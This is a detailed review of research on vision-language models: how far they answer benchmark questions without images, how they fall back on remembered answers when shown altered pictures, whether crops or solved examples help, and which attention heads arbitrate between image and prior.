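Questions about illusions are unusually easy to guess, but models can also guess answers on ordinary benchmarks without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six such benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmarks included MMMU-Pro (academic questions in 30 subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) and VQA-RAD (430 yes/no questions about radiology images). The prompts didn't mention that the image was missing.

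The researchers divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

These figures overstate how much the models could work out, because the mirage score ignores chance. On VQA-RAD, tossing a coin gives 50%. If a model scored 75% with the images, coin-tossing alone would earn it a mirage score of 67%. A fairer measure subtracts chance from both scores:

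share kept above chance = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

The table shows both measures for the models for which the paper lists the number of correct blind answers. Chance is 25% on MMMU-Pro and 20% on MedXpertQA-MM.

| Benchmark | Model (results published 2026) | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
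| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Even after this correction, the models kept between about a third and two thirds of their advantage over guessing without the images. Gemini 3 Pro kept the least, either because it relied more on the images or because it declined to answer more often without them. Asadi and colleagues say every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. That is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, where by their own counts it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

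MMMU-Pro had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. The high scores without the images suggest that such a filter becomes outdated as language models learn more.

A detailed description of a picture is not evidence that a model has looked at it. In a separate test of 200 questions without images, models described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing doubt. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, for example, Gemini 3 Pro answered that there were ninety-eight people in the image.

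The wording of a blind test also affects its result. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they compared. Benchmark designers who use this wording to find guessable questions will miss some of them.

### Guessing, knowledge and memory

A blind score doesn't show why a model's answers are right. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated patterns within a benchmark from knowledge that a model already has. They trained Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth.

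On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, this training raised the blind score by 17.9 points. The model could exploit patterns in the answers, such as "2" being correct for more than half of the counting questions. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions blind. GPT-4o probably relied on what it had learned before the test, which may include some of the questions.

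The same method shows that a blind score near chance can be misleading. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, a benchmark filtered to remove guessable questions. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

Asadi and colleagues took this approach further by training a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions. On a held-out test, it beat the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its base model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. It must have learned patterns in how people or programs write such questions.

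Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy rose on two medical benchmarks when the prompt named them. This suggests that its training data included material from those datasets, although a name can also help by indicating what kind of answer is likely. The standard prompts for MMMU-Pro and the medical benchmarks already named the dataset, so the blind scores in the table include any help from the name.

### When models decline to answer

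A model without the picture should respond that it can't answer. Croteau and Heffernan tested this in *Seeing Is Solving* with 376 middle-school mathematics problems whose figures contain essential information. They ran six models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Grok 2 Vision and Grok 4) on each problem three times with the figure and three times without it.

Without the figure, the models declined to answer in 95.4% to 98.9% of attempts. With it, they solved between 34.0% (Grok 2 Vision) and 57.7% (o4-mini) of the problems in at least two of three attempts.

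The high rate of declining seems to conflict with the results of Asadi and colleagues, but the instructions were very different. Croteau and Heffernan's response format required the model to state whether the problem was solvable, while the multiple-choice prompts used by Asadi and colleagues told models that they must select an answer. The choice of models may matter too, because some often declined even when they had the figure. Grok 4 did so in 31.7% of those attempts.

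The six models gave few answers without the figure, but 101 of those 198 were correct. Croteau and Heffernan call the correct ones "lucky-correct", but luck is unlikely to explain so many if the answers were mostly numbers or expressions. The problems are publicly available, so the models may have remembered some of them. In other cases, they may have assumed something plausible about the missing figure, such as that its parts were equal.

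Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation for why models answer at all. Training penalises a model according to how little probability it gives to the right answer. For the best possible model that ignores images and the best possible model that uses them, the difference in average penalty is

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

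Here H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the question almost determines the answer, both terms are small, and training does little to make the model use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns to decline to answer in those cases.

The researchers therefore trained ten models to decline when a question came with a blank or unrelated image. Before training, the models answered as if they had the right image in 45% to 88% of these cases, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards. Training also made the models sometimes decline questions with valid images. In four training runs of one model, this happened with 3.5% to 25% of valid images.

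### Which blind score should disqualify an item?

Asadi and colleagues propose the strictest rule, which is to discard a question if any of the compared models answers it correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of MMMU-Pro. However, if three models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), so the rule discards many questions that do require the image.

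*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 questions about what people infer from pictures and videos. The model scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. The lower score is about 34 correct answers, but the model got only four questions right in all three of its attempts without the pictures and videos, so a single correct answer can be misleading.

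*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more reasonable rule. Five models answer each question eight times without the image, and the rule discards yes/no questions with an average accuracy above 80% and other questions with an average above 50%. This removed 40.7% of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. If each model independently picked a random answer and repeated it all eight times, the rule would wrongly discard about 3% of yes/no questions and 10% of questions with four options. Models share many priors, so these rates are only rough estimates.

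For an ordinary benchmark, thresholds like these are a sensible starting point if the prompt requires an answer and doesn't mention the missing image. A person can then check the borderline cases. Croteau and Heffernan reviewed every problem that a model had solved without its figure, but reclassified only the six that could be solved from the text alone.

A paired benchmark needs a different rule. A high blind score on an original item confirms that the question has a default answer, which a test of recitation needs, so it is no reason to discard the item. If only the image changes, a blind model can't average more than 50% across a pair, as Goyal and colleagues pointed out for VQA v2.

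If the question changes along with the image, a blind model can get both items right from the wording alone. Designers should discard a pair if the average blind score across its two items is clearly above 50%. If blind models usually get the altered item right, its wording is steering them away from the default answer, and designers should rewrite the question.

### Why the altered image is still necessary

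Imagine a model that recognises every famous logo and recites its number of stripes from memory. If the question doesn't name the brand, the model might score 10% without the image and 100% with the original one. It would gain those 90 points without counting any stripes, so the improvement isn't strong evidence of counting. An altered logo, like those in VLMBias, would show that the model was reciting, because it would still give the original number.

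Hou and colleagues give an example of the problem, in which they showed Qwen3-VL-30B a colour-blindness test and asked which number it contained. The model identified the type of test, recalled that the answer "is often 25" and chose 25. Without the image, it would have had no basis for choosing 25 over another number. The model also mentioned red and orange dots that might form a 25, so it may not have relied on memory alone.

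Comparing a model's answers with and without the image doesn't show whether it looked closely or recited a remembered answer. If the answers differ, the image had some effect, but the model may only have recognised a famous picture and recalled the usual answer. If they match, the model may have ignored the image, or examined it and reached the same answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that when a question comes with an image, the output alone can't show whether the answer relied on it.

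*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) adds a condition in which models receive the image and the answer options but not the question. A model that answers correctly may have recognised the picture, or it may have picked the option that names something visible. A correct answer can therefore mark an item as suspicious, but it doesn't prove recitation.

Asadi and colleagues' filtered benchmarks provide indirect evidence that models sometimes repeat their blind answers when given the image. On the questions left after filtering MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It had answered all of these questions incorrectly without the images, so any answer it repeated was also wrong. Wrong options that seem plausible could also explain the low score.

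An unrelated image of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray, is closer to an altered image than a blank one is. After Ahmed and colleagues' training, models stopped giving unsupported answers about blank images but still gave them about some of these unrelated images. However, the correct response to an unrelated image is to decline to answer, so a model can pass by noticing that something is wrong, whereas an altered image has a definite answer that the model has to find in the picture.

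## Edited photographs: do zoomed crops or worked examples help?

If a model gives the default answer because it missed the altered detail, enlarging that detail should help. If it can detect the detail but relies on its prior, a few solved examples may be enough to show that the question is about this particular picture. Two studies tested these remedies on edited pictures of familiar things. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) marked and enlarged the altered part of each picture. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put solved examples in the prompt.

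### PriVE-Bench: five kinds of altered image

Sun and colleagues, a different team from the one behind VI-Probe, published PriVE-Bench in July 2026. It has 722 original images and 1,469 altered ones, because some originals have several altered versions. The images cover five domains:

- **Existence:** an object lacks a part it normally has.
- **Counting:** an object has an unusual number of parts, such as wings.
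- **Fashion:** a logo or monogram has the wrong elements or layout.
- **Industry:** an everyday object breaks a convention, such as the usual orange of a basketball.
- **Medical:** a brain scan mixes two types of MRI image, which show the same tissue with different contrast. The researchers replaced the tumour in one type with the same tumour from the other, and the model has to judge whether the tumour matches its surroundings.

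The questions come in three formats: yes/no, multiple choice with the default answer as one of the wrong options, and open-ended. The published tables pool the formats, so there is no single guessing rate to compare the scores with.

The test also has three input modes. In the first, the model sees only the original image, where its prior is right, so a model that recites can also answer correctly. In the second, it sees only the altered image, which conflicts with its prior. In the third, it can compare both images, but the labels don't identify which is the original. This mode tests whether the model can use a visible difference that it might not have noticed in a single picture.

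The table shows average scores across the five domains. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy on altered images when the model also received an enlarged view of the relevant part.

| Model (2025) | Original only | Altered only | Bias rate, altered only | Both images | Crop | Zoom panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 54.5% | +4.5 | +4.2 |
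| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 47.4% | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | 49.7% | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% | 41.7% | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | 41.6% | −5.7 | −8.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | 31.9% | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | 41.9% | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | 31.7% | −7.2 | −5.2 |

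The models scored 21 to 52 percentage points lower on altered images than on the originals, and most of their errors on altered images were default answers. Averaged over the two kinds of image, they scored between 49% and 63%, while a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Counting was hardest, with accuracy across the eight models falling from 83.1% on the originals to 17.0% on the altered images, and a bias rate of 77.9%.

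Some domains don't fit this pattern. GPT-5 did better on the altered everyday objects (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), but Gemma-3-27B fell from 86.4% to 21.6% on the same domain. The medical scores are weak evidence of recitation, because the models got only 53.4% of the unaltered scans right. Gemma-3-12B scored 31.1% on the unaltered scans and 66.8% on the altered ones, so it may have tended to report a mismatch either way.

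The prompts also reminded the models of the usual fact before asking the question. Sun and colleagues intended this as a stress test, but the models may have given some default answers because of the reminder. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such a reminder on Qwen3-VL-32B by adding sentences like "Dogs typically have 4 legs." Accuracy on a mixture of normal and altered animals fell only from 33.0% to 28.9%. But without the reminder, the model got just 4.2% of the altered animals right, so that score could hardly fall further.

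### A normal picture for comparison

Seeing both images raised accuracy for seven of the eight models, but usually by much less than they had lost on the altered images. For counting, the average bias rate fell by 20 points and accuracy rose by 12. Most of the difference was a rise in vague, contradictory or otherwise unclassifiable answers, so some models stopped giving the default answer without finding the right one.

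The second image lowered average accuracy on missing parts by 17 points, and InternVL3.5-8B dropped from 31.0% to 1.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the normal object may have strengthened the prior or that the comparison was difficult, but the scores are consistent with either explanation.

### Boxes, crops and zoom panels

In the tool experiments, the researchers prepared the views themselves instead of letting the models operate the tools. A box marks the relevant region, a crop enlarges it, and a zoom panel shows the enlarged region with the full picture. The views contain no words or arrows that could reveal the answer.

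The crops and zoom panels helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but lowered accuracy for nearly all the open models. For InternVL3.5-38B, the crop reduced the bias rate by 2.8 points, but accuracy fell by 5.7 points because more answers were unclear. Different language models judged the open and proprietary models' answers, but this probably doesn't explain the contrast, since each model's results with a crop or zoom panel are compared with its own results without one.

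The type of alteration mattered too. Crops raised average accuracy on everyday objects by 4.4 points, but on counting, boxes, crops and zoom panels each lowered it by at least 3.1 points. On the brain scans, an outline around the tumour raised the two proprietary models' accuracy by 14.3 points and lowered the open models' by 0.8.

The failures are more informative than the successes because the researchers placed each view around the known target. Not knowing where to look therefore can't explain why a model still gave the default answer, but a model that had to find the region itself might gain less than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where possible, so models that reason about what they see in a crop may benefit more.

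These gains are smaller than the 21 points five leading models gained when VLMBias removed the familiar scene. One likely reason is that PriVE-Bench's views still show the familiar object, only larger. The pipeline that improved most in the DataCV challenge also removed or weakened parts of the familiar figure before the model answered.

### Sixteen solved examples

In-context learning means that a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, so the examples can't improve its visual encoder. If they lead the model to count an animal's legs correctly, it must already have had some ability to count them. If they don't help, the model may lack that ability, or the examples may have been inadequate.

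In October 2026, Wang and colleagues at Princeton tested whether solved examples help, using 650 original and 510 altered images across five tasks. They gave the models between 0 and 32 examples from the same task. Each set mixed original and altered images and balanced the possible answers as evenly as its size allowed, so a model could not improve just by copying the most common answer. For each number of examples, they averaged the results over ten different sets.

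The table shows accuracy on original and altered images combined, without examples and with 16.

| Task | What the alteration changes | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Number of an animal's legs | 33.0% → 53.7% | 42.0% → 76.4% |
| Colour | Colour of an animal | 80.8% → 92.3% | 84.3% → 93.9% |
| Shape | Shape of a traffic sign | 87.5% → 97.3% | 94.2% → 99.9% |
| Direction | Direction an object faces | 77.5% → 84.2% | 77.5% → 87.8% |
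| Spatial relation | Position of one object relative to another | 69.2% → 72.2% | 74.2% → 73.4% |

Almost all the improvement from worked examples was on the altered images, which suggests that the examples didn't mainly teach the models how to format an answer. Better formatting should have raised accuracy on both kinds of image.

| Model (tested 2026) | Originals, no examples | Originals, 16 examples | Altered, no examples | Altered, 16 examples | Gap, before → after |
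|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.9% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 76.0% | 26 → 9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 87.5% | 67.1% | 86.1% | 21 → 1 points |

Scores on the original images stayed nearly the same here, so the models had not simply switched to unusual answers. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, gained 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 on originals. In VI-Probe, by contrast, an instruction to ignore prior knowledge lowered GPT-5's score on the originals.

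The exact size of the gain is less certain. The overall results show that Qwen3-VL-32B gained 15 points on altered images, but the scores for individual tasks imply that it started at only about 50% and gained about 22. The paper also reports that the model got worse at counting normal animals' legs, while the paper's other counting scores imply that it improved. In both sets of figures, most of the gain comes from the altered images.

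With examples, the versions of five model families with roughly 30 billion parameters gained between 9.7 and 30.3 points on the two kinds of image combined. Not all of the gain comes from overcoming priors. Qwen3.5-27B, which gained the most, also improved from 15.0% to 99.9% at judging the direction of simple computer-drawn objects, for which it should have had no strong prior. For that model, the examples must also have clarified the task or the answer format.

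### What the examples teach

Examples of altered animals might only warn a model that the usual answer is often wrong. Wang and colleagues tried other kinds of examples with Qwen3-VL-32B on leg counting. In these runs, the model scored 32.1% without examples.

| 16 examples in the prompt | Accuracy on leg counting |
|---|---|
| Animals with their leg counts | 54.4% |
| Plain shapes with their number | 43.5% |
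| Animals with their colours | 34.6% |
| Traffic signs with their shapes | 25.2% |
| Blank pictures with leg counts | 28.4% |

The plain shapes contained no altered animals but still produced about half of the full gain, so a warning about altered animals can't explain the whole effect. The examples seem to have prompted the model to count what was in the picture. The blank pictures lowered accuracy, which rules out prompt length as the cause.

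The answers in the examples also influenced larger models more. When the researchers shuffled the answers to 32 examples of simple shapes, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 57.5%, compared with 81.1% without examples. The score of the smallest model, which has two billion parameters, hardly changed. Smaller models generally gained less from correct examples, and some did much worse, possibly because 16 or 32 pictures made the prompt too long for them to handle well.

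The direction task is weaker evidence than the others. Its originals all face front, back, left or right, and its altered images all face up or down. Examples could therefore help by making a model more likely to answer "up" or "down", even if it uses the picture no better. This can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-VL-8B was given the same examples and did worse on the altered images.

Examples also helped less when the visual task was hard. For altered animals, the gains were smaller with four or five legs than with fewer. With 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number for a model to remember, examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15. Getting a model to set aside its remembered answer is therefore of limited use if it can't count reliably.

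### Why examples helped less in VLMBias

Vo and colleagues had concluded that examples don't help, although GPT-4.1 had improved considerably and only o4-mini had hardly changed. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to too few examples and too little variety in the answers. Several differences between the studies could matter:

| | VLMBias | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 2 | Up to 32 |
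| Answers in the examples | 4 and 5 legs | 1 to 5 legs |
| Altered test animals | 3 or 5 legs, always one extra | 1 to 5 legs, some with legs removed |
| Models | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Open models from five families |

The number of legs may matter as much as the number of examples. Wang and colleagues found that examples helped least with five-legged animals, which make up three quarters of the animals in VLMBias. This fits o4-mini's failure to count the legs even after a hint had removed most of its default answers.

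Accuracy also depends on which examples are used. Qwen3-VL-32B's counting accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the ten sets of 16 examples, so a single pair could easily be unrepresentative. Giving GPT-4.1 and o4-mini 16 varied examples on the original VLMBias animals would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts.

### How the altered pictures are made and checked

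For the counting task, Wang and colleagues had Google's Gemini redraw animal pictures from VLMBias and then change the number of legs, keeping the background, lighting and camera angle the same. For the colour task, Gemini drew six species in their usual colours and then recoloured them, for example turning a black raven pink. Gemini may not produce a usable picture when told to draw something like a three-legged peacock.

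Two of the researchers then checked each picture separately without knowing the intended answer. They answered the same question as the models and looked for hidden body parts, blurred details and visible signs of editing. A picture stayed in the test only if both chose the intended answer and found no such problems. They accepted 510 of the 936 altered pictures.

| Task | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
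|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 302 | 110 | 36.4% |
| Colour | 135 | 120 | 88.9% |
| Shape | 133 | 120 | 90.2% |
| Direction | 158 | 80 | 50.6% |
| Spatial relation | 208 | 80 | 38.5% |

Recolouring a raven leaves its body intact, while adding or removing a leg requires the generator to redraw the body convincingly. The generator may also share the models' priors, as in VLMBias, but the acceptance rates can't measure this because pictures were also rejected for being unclear. If the researchers had trusted the editing instructions instead of checking the pictures, nearly two thirds of the altered leg-counting items would have been ambiguous, flawed or wrongly labelled.

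The checks also select pictures in which two people could easily identify the alteration. This makes the test fairer to the models, but those two people's answers can't be used as an independent measure of human accuracy.

### Why the originals also went through the image generator

If the originals were camera photographs and the altered pictures came from Gemini, the two groups would differ in more than the number of legs. Models might do worse on generated pictures in general, which would widen the accuracy gap even if they weren't reciting remembered answers. They might also use traces of the generator as a clue. Worked examples increase this second risk, because a model could learn from them that pictures with a certain texture tend to have unusual answers.

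Wang and colleagues therefore used Gemini to generate or redraw the originals too, and reduced all the pictures to the same size. This removes the most obvious difference between the original and altered pictures, but smaller ones may remain. An altered raven, for example, has gone through the generator twice, first to be drawn and then to be recoloured, while the original has gone through only once. Sending the originals through a second edit that changes nothing important would be a stricter control.

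PriVE-Bench has less protection against this problem. Its non-medical originals include both web pictures and generated ones, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that editing may have left traces in the altered versions. Models may also have seen some of the web pictures during training. For the brain scans, a program copied the tumour from one real scan into another, without using an image generator.

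### ContraSense: strange scenes without ordinary partners

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, November 2026) generated the strange scenes in ContraSense from scratch instead of editing existing pictures. GPT-4.1 wrote descriptions of scenes that contradict common sense, with six multiple-choice questions about each, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev drew the scenes. They include objects in unlikely places, odd colours or materials, extreme sizes, physical impossibilities, and objects in a contradictory state, such as a burning ice cube.

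Five reviewers checked 18,000 candidates for pictures that did not match their descriptions and questions that gave away their answers, such as "What color is the green tiger in the image?" They kept 4,698 questions. The main scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 783, which is 4,698 divided by six, so the benchmark apparently has 783 pictures. If so, only about 4% of the generated scenes remained.

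A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions correctly. GPT-4.1 did so for 60.0% of the strange scenes, GPT-4o for 52.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 52.0%, compared with 96.0% for people. All eight models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so these scores don't represent the best models of late 2026.

ContraSense includes a comparison set of ordinary scenes, but they are not paired with the strange ones. Lin and colleagues generated them separately, using a similar prompt that asked for scenes consistent with common sense. GPT-4.1 scored 86.1% on the ordinary scenes, 26 points more than on the strange ones, and the gaps for the other models were 33 to 45 points. Since the two sets show different scenes, some of this gap may come from harder objects, more cluttered pictures or harder questions in the strange set.

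The strange set also includes a question about what is anomalous in the picture, which the ordinary set replaces with a question about common sense. When the researchers replaced the pictures with visual noise, the models still answered the common-sense question correctly more than 95% of the time on average. Including a question that models can answer without looking raises the ordinary set's score and widens the difference between the sets.

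Many of the other questions have little to do with what makes a scene strange. GPT-4.1 got 45.0% right on questions the researchers selected for being about the strange feature. Even these errors may not come from reciting a remembered answer. The models tended to prefer some answer positions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose A almost seven times as often as E after adjustment for the position of the right answer. The scoring program also recorded A whenever it could not find a letter in the response.

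The high human score shows the questions are answerable, so ContraSense is good evidence that these models understood unusual scenes less well than people did. It can't show how often the models recited a remembered answer, because it doesn't record which wrong answer to each question would come from memory.

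## Inside the model: where a strawberry's remembered red meets the blue in the image

A wrong answer about an altered picture doesn't show whether the model registered the altered detail before it gave the default answer. Researchers can look for the detail in the model's activations, then change those activations and see whether the answer changes. These methods need open weights, so they don't cover the leading proprietary models.

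### Blue strawberries and two questions

Much of this work uses *Visual CounterFact*, a dataset of everyday objects in the wrong colour or size that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. For the colour images, they found a picture of each object on a white background and changed the object's hue but kept its texture and shading. They picked the new colour from the five common colours that LLaVA-NeXT, an open VLM, rated least likely for that object.

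In June 2026, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues used 467 of the 469 recoloured objects in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They left out the radish and the spider because their old and new colours overlapped. For a blue strawberry, they asked "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" The right answers are blue and red, respectively.

The five models have between 3 and 10 billion parameters. When asked for the colour shown, they were right about at least 86% of the recoloured objects. When asked for the usual colour of the same objects, they were right only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, compared with more than 91% when the picture showed the normal colour. Their main mistake was to give the colour in the picture when the question asked for general knowledge, which is the opposite of reciting a remembered answer.

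### Copying numbers from one run to another

A language model processes image patches and words in a series of layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every position in the sequence, and the next layer updates each list using information from earlier positions. The model produces its answer from the list at the last position. Activation patching tests which of these numbers affect the answer. For the blue strawberry, it works like this:

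1. Run the model with the "here" question and save its internal numbers. It answers "blue".
2. Run it with the same picture and the "usually" question. It answers "red".
3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer replace the list at the last position with the saved list from the first run. Let the remaining layers continue as normal.
4. Check the answer. If it is now "blue", the copied numbers were enough to change it. If it is still "red", they didn't yet contain what decides the colour, or later layers overwrote them.

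Lietzow and colleagues also copied in the other direction, from the "usually" run into the "here" run. To measure partial effects, they used the difference *m* between the model's internal scores for "red" and "blue":

restoration = (*m* after copying − *m* in the receiving run) / (*m* in the source run − *m* in the receiving run)

Suppose *m* is 4 in the "usually" run and −6 in the "here" run. If copying moves the "usually" run from 4 to −1, the restoration is (−1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.5. The answer changes to "blue", although copying produces only half the difference between the runs.

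### A few heads switch the answer to red

In all five models, copying from the "here" run first changed at least half of the answers at an earlier layer than copying from the "usually" run did. These layers were 18 and 21 of 28 in the larger Qwen model, and 12 and 31 of 32 in LLaVA-NeXT. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the visual answer forms before the remembered one.

They then copied the output of one attention head at a time. Each layer has several heads, which gather information from other positions. Copying most heads' outputs had almost no effect, but between 8 and 24 heads per model clearly moved the answer towards the one given in the run they were copied from. To test whether the model needed these heads, the researchers set their outputs at the last position to zero.

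| Model | Items analysed | Heads removed | "Red" became "blue" | "Blue" became "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly gave the colour shown even when asked for the usual one. In PaliGemma-3B, removing a single head changed 58.7% of the remembered answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none of the heads the researchers list changed more than 9.4% on its own, so the effect in that model depends on many heads together.

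The heads seem to do two jobs. A few in the last layers write the colour word into the model's activations. Most of the others don't output anything that points to a colour word, so they probably control which information later parts of the model use. In the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, the important heads gave the picture about 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention for the "here" question. In PaliGemma, the heads' attention hardly changed, but they picked up different information.

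The heads are not specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues found nearly all the same heads when they repeated the analysis with strange scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, where the remembered answer is "snow" and the visual one is "sand". Removing the heads identified on these scenes changed 38% to 59% of the remembered answers but only 4% to 14% of the visual ones. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and for LLaVA-NeXT the difference could be due to chance.

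### Is the picture really the default?

Lietzow and colleagues describe the visual answer as the default, which the remembered answer has to override. But the two runs differed only in the question, so the search was bound to find heads that respond to the wording. Those heads may carry the instruction to give the usual colour, instead of the memory that strawberries are red. Without that instruction, a model would report the colour in the image. The researchers acknowledge that the asymmetry may partly reflect how the models handle the two prompts.

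Lietzow and colleagues also ran a check that kept the question the same and changed the picture, and the result was less one-sided. Removing the heads found this way changed 40.6% of the visual answers and 1.4% of the remembered ones in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 32.1% and 3.8% in LLaVA-NeXT. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The researchers stress that even 40.6% is well below the 68% to 96% in the main experiment. Still, in these three models the visual answer also depends on particular heads, so it isn't simply what remains when the memory heads are removed.

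Removing parts of a model can also be misleading. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that when they blocked the route by which visual information normally reached the answer, models could switch to another route and still answer correctly. The "blue" that remains after some heads are removed may therefore have arrived by a route the intact model doesn't normally use.

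### Switching on request is not recitation

The main analysis includes only items for which a model answered both questions correctly. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that was 73 of 467 items. The results therefore explain how a model switches between two answers on request, but the analysis leaves out every case of recitation.

The same heads might still be responsible. If they are, removing them from a model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog should make it answer "five" more often. Lietzow and colleagues did not try this, but it would directly test whether their explanation extends to recitation.

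In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) came closer to an unprompted conflict by using prompts that didn't specify whether to rely on the picture or general knowledge. They showed LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3 pictures such as a wolf howling at the sun, with unfinished sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". The models still preferred the usual word, here "moon", in about a quarter of cases. The attention heads that pushed the answer towards the picture and those that pushed it towards stored knowledge were both concentrated in the last layers, and changing their attention could shift the answer either way. However, "moon" is a reasonable way to finish that sentence, so these cases aren't clear errors.

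Colour may also be an unusually easy case. A strawberry's colour covers most of the object, while an extra leg is a small detail that the model has to find and count. Without worked examples, the models in Wang and colleagues' study did far better on colour than on leg counting.

The internal route can also differ between tasks. Salazar and colleagues copied internal values between runs of Qwen3-VL-4B with different pictures and found that the model took an object's identity directly from the image positions. Information about where one object was relative to another first moved to the words of the question. Even adding a list of possible answers to the prompt changed the route for object recognition. Heads that settle a conflict about colour therefore might not settle one about legs or line lengths.

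### When a blue banana comes out yellow

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) examined the failures of ten models on 493 recoloured objects from a version of the same dataset. They counted an item as a failure if the model's final internal score was higher for the usual colour than for the colour shown. They measured how much the model's earlier internal numbers differed between the recoloured picture and the normal one. If the models had failed to register the colour, this difference should have been much smaller for the failures than for the successes. It was about the same size in both groups, and dividing the successes' difference by the failures' gave a ratio between 0.81 and 1.20 in every model. Simple classifiers could also identify the colour from the internal numbers about equally well in both groups.

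This is good evidence that colour information usually reaches the language model, but many of these "failures" may have been items that the model answered correctly. InternVL2 failed on 43% of the objects by the researchers' measure, yet its accuracy on 293 of them in a later experiment was 83.6%.

Their patching experiment doesn't explain the failures either. They copied the numbers at every position from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. This changed the answer from the colour shown to the usual colour in 60% to 84% of cases. A model that always relied on the picture would also change its answer, because the copied numbers came from a picture of a yellow banana. The result shows that the colour in the picture passes through those layers and affects the answer.

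Copying only the last position at those layers changed almost nothing, probably because later layers could still read "blue" from the image positions. Lietzow and colleagues got large effects from the last position alone, but mostly in later layers, and they kept the picture the same.

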